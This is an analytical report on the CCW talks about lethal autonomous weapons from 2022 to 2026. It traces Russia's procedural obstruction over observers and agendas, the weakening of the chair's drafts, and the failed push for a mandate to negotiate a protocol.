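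Austria replied that any delegation can already raise a point of order if a speaker strays from the subject. It added that the chapter was clearly meant to let observers take an active part, and that the Red Cross and campaign groups had been instrumental in creating the Convention. Germany asked whether an annual meeting had the authority to reinterpret the rules so drastically that it came close to amending them. These are good answers. Clearer rules might be worth having, but under Russia's terms observers could comment only after states had finished their discussion. A state that wants such a change can propose an amendment rather than make it a condition for starting a meeting.

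Russia spoke six times in the opening debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024). Its ally Belarus spoke twice, and Varella does not list it among the states that rejected the terms. After hours of closed consultations, the chair proposed continuing informally, without a webcast but with interpretation and other services. Russia wanted the final report to say that the parties had decided to meet informally, but most speakers called it a practical arrangement by the chair. States agreed to record that the chair had made the proposal, that no state had objected and that it set no precedent.

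Observers, including the Red Cross and several campaign groups, spoke only in the informal debate and off camera. Russia had demanded much the same in 2023, though it had failed to change the rules.

Some restrictions on observers in this period did not come from Russia. In 2024 the expert group's Dutch chair held separate consultations for states and for observers, and Stop Killer Robots complained that he had discussed the draft elements only at a meeting for states parties. Neither the coalition nor Varella attributes these arrangements to Russia.

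### How much time the disputes cost

| Meeting | Days scheduled | Time lost to the dispute | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, March 2022 | 5 | 2 days, on the agenda | Informal for the other 3 days, no webcast |
| Expert group, July 2022 | 5 | Unmeasured, on observers and formalities | Formal until the last evening |
| Annual meeting, November 2022 | 3 | Unmeasured | Formal until the last evening |
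| Expert group, March and May 2023 | 10 | Unmeasured | Mostly formal, with closed talks at the end |
| Annual meeting, November 2023 | 3 | 1 day, on observers | Informal apart from two plenary meetings |
| Annual meeting, November 2024 | 3 | Almost 1 day, on observers | Informal, no webcast |

Of the ten days planned for the expert group in 2022, two were spent on the agenda, three were informal and five were formal. Damico made up some of the time by holding extra informal meetings between the sessions. Boulanin judges that in July Russia's comments on formalities, which Cuba and India sometimes echoed, significantly reduced the time for discussing proposals. According to Moyes, seven states, including Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, also took up half a day that week with a proposal to call the Convention the only appropriate forum for the subject.

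The limit on meeting days reduced the group's meeting time more than all of these disputes combined. In 2023 the group had ten days, half of the twenty most states had sought. The dispute over the agenda in March 2022 had taken up two days.

However, more time would not necessarily have produced a stronger result. In 2021 the group met for 20 days and could not agree on a substantive report, while in 2023 it met for ten days and agreed on more than it had in 2022. Extra days would have helped states work out details, but Russia and others also objected to the content.

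The disputes may also have made it harder to find people to run the meetings. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reports that the Eastern European states gave up their right to nominate a president for the 2026 review conference, and finds this unsurprising given the earlier obstruction. In 2022, Moyes doubted that Brazil would want to keep chairing the expert group, but Damico stayed for another year.

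### What the chair's drafts lost

In July 2022 Damico's first draft of the group's report set out possible limits on the design and use of autonomous weapons, the human involvement that humanitarian law requires, and states' responsibility for violations. Nearly all delegations worked on this text constructively for most of the week, even where they disagreed over wording. On the final day the chair consulted some delegations in private, including Russia's, and returned at 5:15 p.m. with a much shorter version.

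Stop Killer Robots says that the new version had "zero substance". The UN's text of the adopted report mostly supports this. It no longer includes the sections on prohibitions and regulations, or any account of how much human control the law requires. Apart from its list of states' proposals, the report mainly affirms that humanitarian law applies. But it also says that a state is responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons, which was one of the draft's subjects.

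The evidence ties these cuts closely to Russia. According to the campaign coalition, Russia objected throughout the week to including any prohibitions or regulations, and on the last evening it refused all changes to the shortened text, even grammatical corrections. Cuba and India had also criticised the draft, and because the decisive talks were private, it isn't possible to say which state insisted on each deletion.

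The draft of May 2023 was more detailed, and 52 states supported it in a joint statement. It included a working description of the weapons, similar to the one states accepted in 2026. States would not be allowed to use such a weapon if they could not anticipate and control its effects as humanitarian law requires. The draft also called for:

- limits, where appropriate, on the weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its operation
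- weapons that are sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable
- the ability, where feasible, for those responsible to interrupt or disable the weapon
- procedures for reporting and investigating incidents that may have broken the law.

The adopted report kept less of this. Its main prohibition, as Article 36 quotes it, is that the weapons "must not be used if they are incapable of being used" in compliance with humanitarian law. That adds nothing, because the law already forbids such use. The report kept the limits on targets, duration, area and scale, but only as measures states should impose "where necessary", and it dropped the wording on predictability, explainability and traceability. The coalition says the report contains no working description of the weapons and recognises the need for control without explaining what control requires. Still, the coalition's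 word "meaningless" is too strong. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* notes that the text requires states to ensure compliance with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, and the 2022 report had not mentioned limits on use.

Russia probably opposed the passage on predictability, since it later listed nearly the same words among the terms it could not accept. Other cuts are harder to attribute. The coalition blames Russia and other states that invest in these weapons. Acheson says that Russia and the United States were both stalling "through different tactics". According to Bruun, Canada, Israel and the United States were among the states that kept the term "human control" out of the agreed language in 2021, so they may also be partly responsible for the vague wording on control in 2023. The United States had also co-sponsored draft articles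 in 2023 that would base prohibitions on existing humanitarian law, and the surviving prohibition fits that approach.

Article 36 suggests that Russia and the United States conceded just enough to discourage other states from moving the talks to another forum. This is a guess about their motives, but Russia did argue the following year that talks in New York would undermine those in Geneva.

The May draft also proposed that the group's next mandate be to develop "a single set of measures". The group could not agree on this and left the mandate to the annual meeting. In November 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an instrument. Varella and Acheson dismissed the new wording as only an illusion of progress towards negotiations. Yet Russia, which in 2021 had rejected a mandate to work towards an "instrument", now accepted the word on the condition that the mandate did not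 prejudge the instrument's nature. The group met for its ten days in 2024, as in the previous two years, and began drafting the elements.

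## How a mandate to negotiate failed in 2026, and who blocked it

The expert group held 30 days of formal meetings on the elements over three years. Its last session opened on 31 August 2026 and ran into the early hours of Saturday 5 September, when the group adopted a report by consensus. The review conference in November had to decide what to do with it.

### The last day of the expert group

Much of the text changed at the very end. On the Wednesday, Mexico was still welcoming wording on "predictability, explainability and traceability", and delegations were discussing whether to soften it with words such as "adequately", according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). On the Friday, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, citing two unnamed diplomats, that most countries supported the draft but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes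 and deletions (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

*The Washington Post* later published a fuller account, which IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, with the UN's cameras off and campaign groups out of the room. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many others. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it reviewed.

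Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, published its own list of deletions. Several governments added theirs at a preparatory meeting the following week, which the UN recorded in another machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Between them, these accounts show that the text lost:

- the requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable, along with the wording on explainability and traceability
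- a reference to ethical considerations
- a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack
- references to the design and development of the weapons
- legal reviews of a weapon after someone has modified it
- a prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit.

Brazil regretted the last of these in particular, because it considers that prohibition part of existing law.

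The rule on reviewing targets is the hardest to assess. If it meant that a person had to look at every target, it would have ruled out autonomous weapons, which by definition attack without further human intervention. The military powers were never likely to accept that. The actual wording may have been narrower. Norway's list of losses includes human authorisation for "material modifications to mission and target parameters", which would be needed only if a weapon departed from the limits its user had set.

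The adopted report still contains the agreed description of the weapons and says that control and human judgement are necessary for complying with the law. It also calls for measures against bias, and for people to be able to understand a weapon's use and its likely effects, which partly replaces the earlier word "predictable". But Italy noted that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", so setting a weapon's limits before launch might be enough. The ICRC called the report a missed opportunity because it mostly recalls general rules and gives little operational guidance. France was more positive and said the report confirmed the two-tier approach, but Cuba said that approach was missing.

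No account shows which deletions came from the United States and which from Russia. Russia had rejected both the wording on predictability and the discussion of ethics in earlier papers, so those two cuts fit its known position. The United States told the preparatory meeting that the group had simply run out of time to settle when modified weapons should be reviewed. Norway, which wanted a stronger text, also said that some measures had not matured in time. Austria, however, blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for fundamental changes at the last minute.

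### The dispute over observers

The parties to the Convention's protocols on explosive remnants of war and on mines and booby traps held their annual meetings in the week before the review conference. Neither meeting adopted an agenda. Russia had made its consent conditional on new limits for observers, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026).

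Observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of each day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". In 2024 Russia had wanted observers to wait until states had finished every substantive item, so a daily slot was in one respect more generous. But if any state party complained of a breach, the chair would have to stop the whole segment. This rule made the offer much worse, because one state could silence every observer over one observer's remark.

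Russia's target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia said the EU had "continued to abuse its status". Ireland replied that Russia's terms amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and Germany objected that they would take powers away from the president of the conference. The United States, the United Kingdom and Panama also criticised the terms. The terms would not have protected Russia from criticism, since all 27 EU members are parties to the Convention and can condemn the war in their own names.

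Russia repeated the demand and blocked the agenda when the review conference opened on 16 November. The dispute remained unresolved. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks went ahead informally to get around Russia's veto and that Russia kept out the observers, including the EU.

Russia therefore got more than it had asked for, because its own terms would have given observers a daily slot. It is less clear whether the dispute affected the outcome. States were debating the mandate by Tuesday and continued until early on Saturday, so they lost about one day out of five. On Friday, BNN Bloomberg's *Global leaders struggle on whether to regulate ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026) carried an AFP report that Russia "in particular" had slowed the week's talks. But by then the delegations had spent days on a few words,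 and an extra day would not have given Russia a reason to accept them.

### From a protocol to "an instrument"

Supporters of a treaty came to the conference with a majority. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the Convention. The supporters' main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but about a dozen states and the ICRC wanted to finish within a year.

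The most detailed account of what happened to the proposal comes from Løvold's newsletter, published by Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work and criticises the opponents of negotiations. The drafts it quotes are specific and the final text is public, but its account of who refused what relies on unnamed delegates.

| Time | Wording of the mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
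| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
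| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

On Thursday the disputed phrases were in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording that someone has not accepted. The proposed alternative to "negotiate" came from the group's 2023 mandate to "consider and formulate" elements, and accepting it would have given the group much the same task again. Delegations also argued over the instrument's purpose. Under one draft, it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary".

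Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the Convention is already a framework with protocols attached. Treaty supporters soon dropped the term, and over the next few hours also gave up the commitment to a protocol. According to Løvold, they made these concessions to win over Russia and the United States.

By two in the morning the draft no longer required a treaty. Russia still refused it, reportedly because it contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. That may have been true, or it may have been a bargaining tactic to pressure other delegations into making concessions.

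The second objection is stranger, because the Convention's full title refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions" on certain weapons, and in September Russia had accepted a report that France described as containing "clear prohibitions". Russia could answer that those prohibitions only restate existing law, whereas the same words in a mandate would invite new prohibitions. If so, it was refusing to let the next round of talks start from the assumption that new rules were needed.

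Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30. According to Stanciuc, the group is to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law and report back in 2028, and the decision does not mention a binding instrument. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. The parties could still adopt the result as a protocol one day, though any of them could block that too.

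Only the deadline remains from the original proposal. The United States also made a concession, since it had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

### One state or several

Campaign groups have long described Russia as the main obstacle. In 2022 Stop Killer Robots wrote of a "Russian led deadlock", and in 2024 Varella wrote that Russia had taken that year's annual meeting "hostage". Both favour a treaty, but Bruun's more detached account for SIPRI also identified Russia as the main opponent of a stronger mandate in 2021. The Arms Control Association reported that in an earlier round Israel, Russia and the United States all opposed negotiations on a ban, but it was Russia that blocked consensus.

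In 2026, too, Russia is the only state that any account names as blocking the agenda or holding out against the two o'clock text.

Resistance extended well beyond Russia. Lex International, quoted in The Express Tribune (2026), named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations. The list comes from an advocate, but the governments' own statements in September largely support it. India asked for a mandate to "continue deliberations" and exchange good practices. Israel wanted to continue "the constructive discussion". The United States said it was ready to work on an instrument over several years, with more meetings and specialised subgroups, but wanted that work to clarify how existing law applies.

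Other evidence of wider resistance is weaker because its sources are anonymous. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules in November. In public, the British, South Korean and Japanese delegations had said only that the next mandate should have consensus or broad support. Le Poidevin reports that the United States formally approached at least six countries through diplomatic channels about the September draft, and that its position had hardened over six months. One diplomat saw the approaches as an effort to reach agreement, so they are not clear evidence of obstruction.

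Some European governments were also willing to accept something other than a protocol. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument".

Cuba sided with Russia several times in 2021 and 2022, but by September 2026 it was calling for a new protocol and complaining that the agreed text was too weak. India and the United States were already reluctant about a treaty in 2021, and the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* described Russia and the United States as opposing the supporters of a ban that year. The American position has therefore been an obstacle to a treaty for years, even when American diplomats were helping to draft texts.

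The sequence of drafts in November helps divide the responsibility a little more precisely. Treaty supporters gave up the word "protocol" on Friday night, while trying to satisfy both the United States and Russia. Several other governments reportedly opposed binding rules too, so the word would probably have been dropped even if Russia had been absent. The words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" stayed in the text until Russia refused them, which makes Russia much more clearly responsible for their removal.

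Even that conclusion is not certain, because a government that dislikes a text has no reason to object if it knows that another will. There is no account of whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock draft. If Russia had not objected, the conference might have agreed to negotiate an instrument of undecided legal force, or another government might have objected.

### The consensus rule

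A third explanation is that the consensus rule is at fault. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Any state can then gain "disproportionate leverage" by withholding its agreement.

Russia also applies the consensus rule broadly. At the September meeting, it opposed discussing explosive weapons in populated areas and argued that the committee could take up a new subject only if the proposal already had consensus, which would let one state prevent a discussion as well as a decision.

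The consensus rule alone does not explain the deadlock. It lets a determined minority stop a treaty, but only if some government wants to. The parties agreed on the blinding-laser protocol by consensus, and Norway reminded the September meeting that they had adopted negotiating mandates on explosive remnants of war the same way in the early 2000s. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador and outgoing chair of the expert group, defended the practice. States with very different armies and legal views had agreed on the September report, and he thought this showed the Convention's continuing value.

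The consensus rule also favours whichever side is less worried about the talks failing. Brazil had said in September that merely continuing the old mandate was "not an acceptable outcome", and Ireland had called more conceptual discussion inappropriate. But in the final hours both softened their positions, as did Austria and Belgium. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing. The group's mandate had expired, so without a decision there would have been no body to continue the talks.

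Russia says in its defence that it has been open about what it wants. At the preparatory meeting, it repeated its legal arguments and said that the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions". It also welcomed the September report and promised to work constructively on the next mandate. In a 2025 statement, Russia praised the group for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' "legitimate defence interests".

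This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Russia acted in bad faith over the mandate. Russia said in September that it would accept discussions, and in November it accepted little more than that. Under the Convention's practice, it was entitled to refuse. The defence is less convincing on the agenda, because a government that had promised to be constructive could have raised its complaint about the EU without holding up the whole conference.

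### Proposals to negotiate elsewhere

Before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process". The models were the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, both of which willing states negotiated outside the Convention. After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about the subject would have to negotiate elsewhere.

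Panama suggested staying within the Convention and exploring Article 8, under which a majority of the parties can have a conference convened on a proposed protocol. The 70 parties that favour negotiations would be enough to call one. But the conference might still follow the custom of deciding by consensus, and Russia could attend.

The main objection to leaving the Convention is that a treaty without the leading military powers would bind few of the states that build these weapons. Singapore said in September that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside it. The precedents partly support this, because neither Russia nor the United States has joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. India and South Korea also warned against splitting the talks, and Russia calls any move to another forum counterproductive.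 At least one supporter of a clear negotiating mandate, South Africa, also cautioned against taking the subject outside the Convention, since that could deepen existing divisions.

Singapore's objection also applies to a protocol under the Convention, because Russia could decline to join that too. The advantage of keeping the talks under the Convention is that the military powers help write the text and may find it easier to accept later. That advantage mattered more while supporters could hope for a strong text. In September they accepted a weaker report to keep Russia and the United States on board, and in November they gave up the commitment to a protocol for the same reason.

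A treaty negotiated outside the Convention could have stricter rules, and it would bind the countries that joined, including any that might otherwise buy autonomous weapons. At a meeting in September, the Philippines argued that the great military powers should not be the main voices on the subject, because these weapons concern every country. But a separate treaty would need governments willing to lead it, and several of the most likely leaders, including Brazil and Norway, had said at the same meeting that the Convention was the best place for the work.
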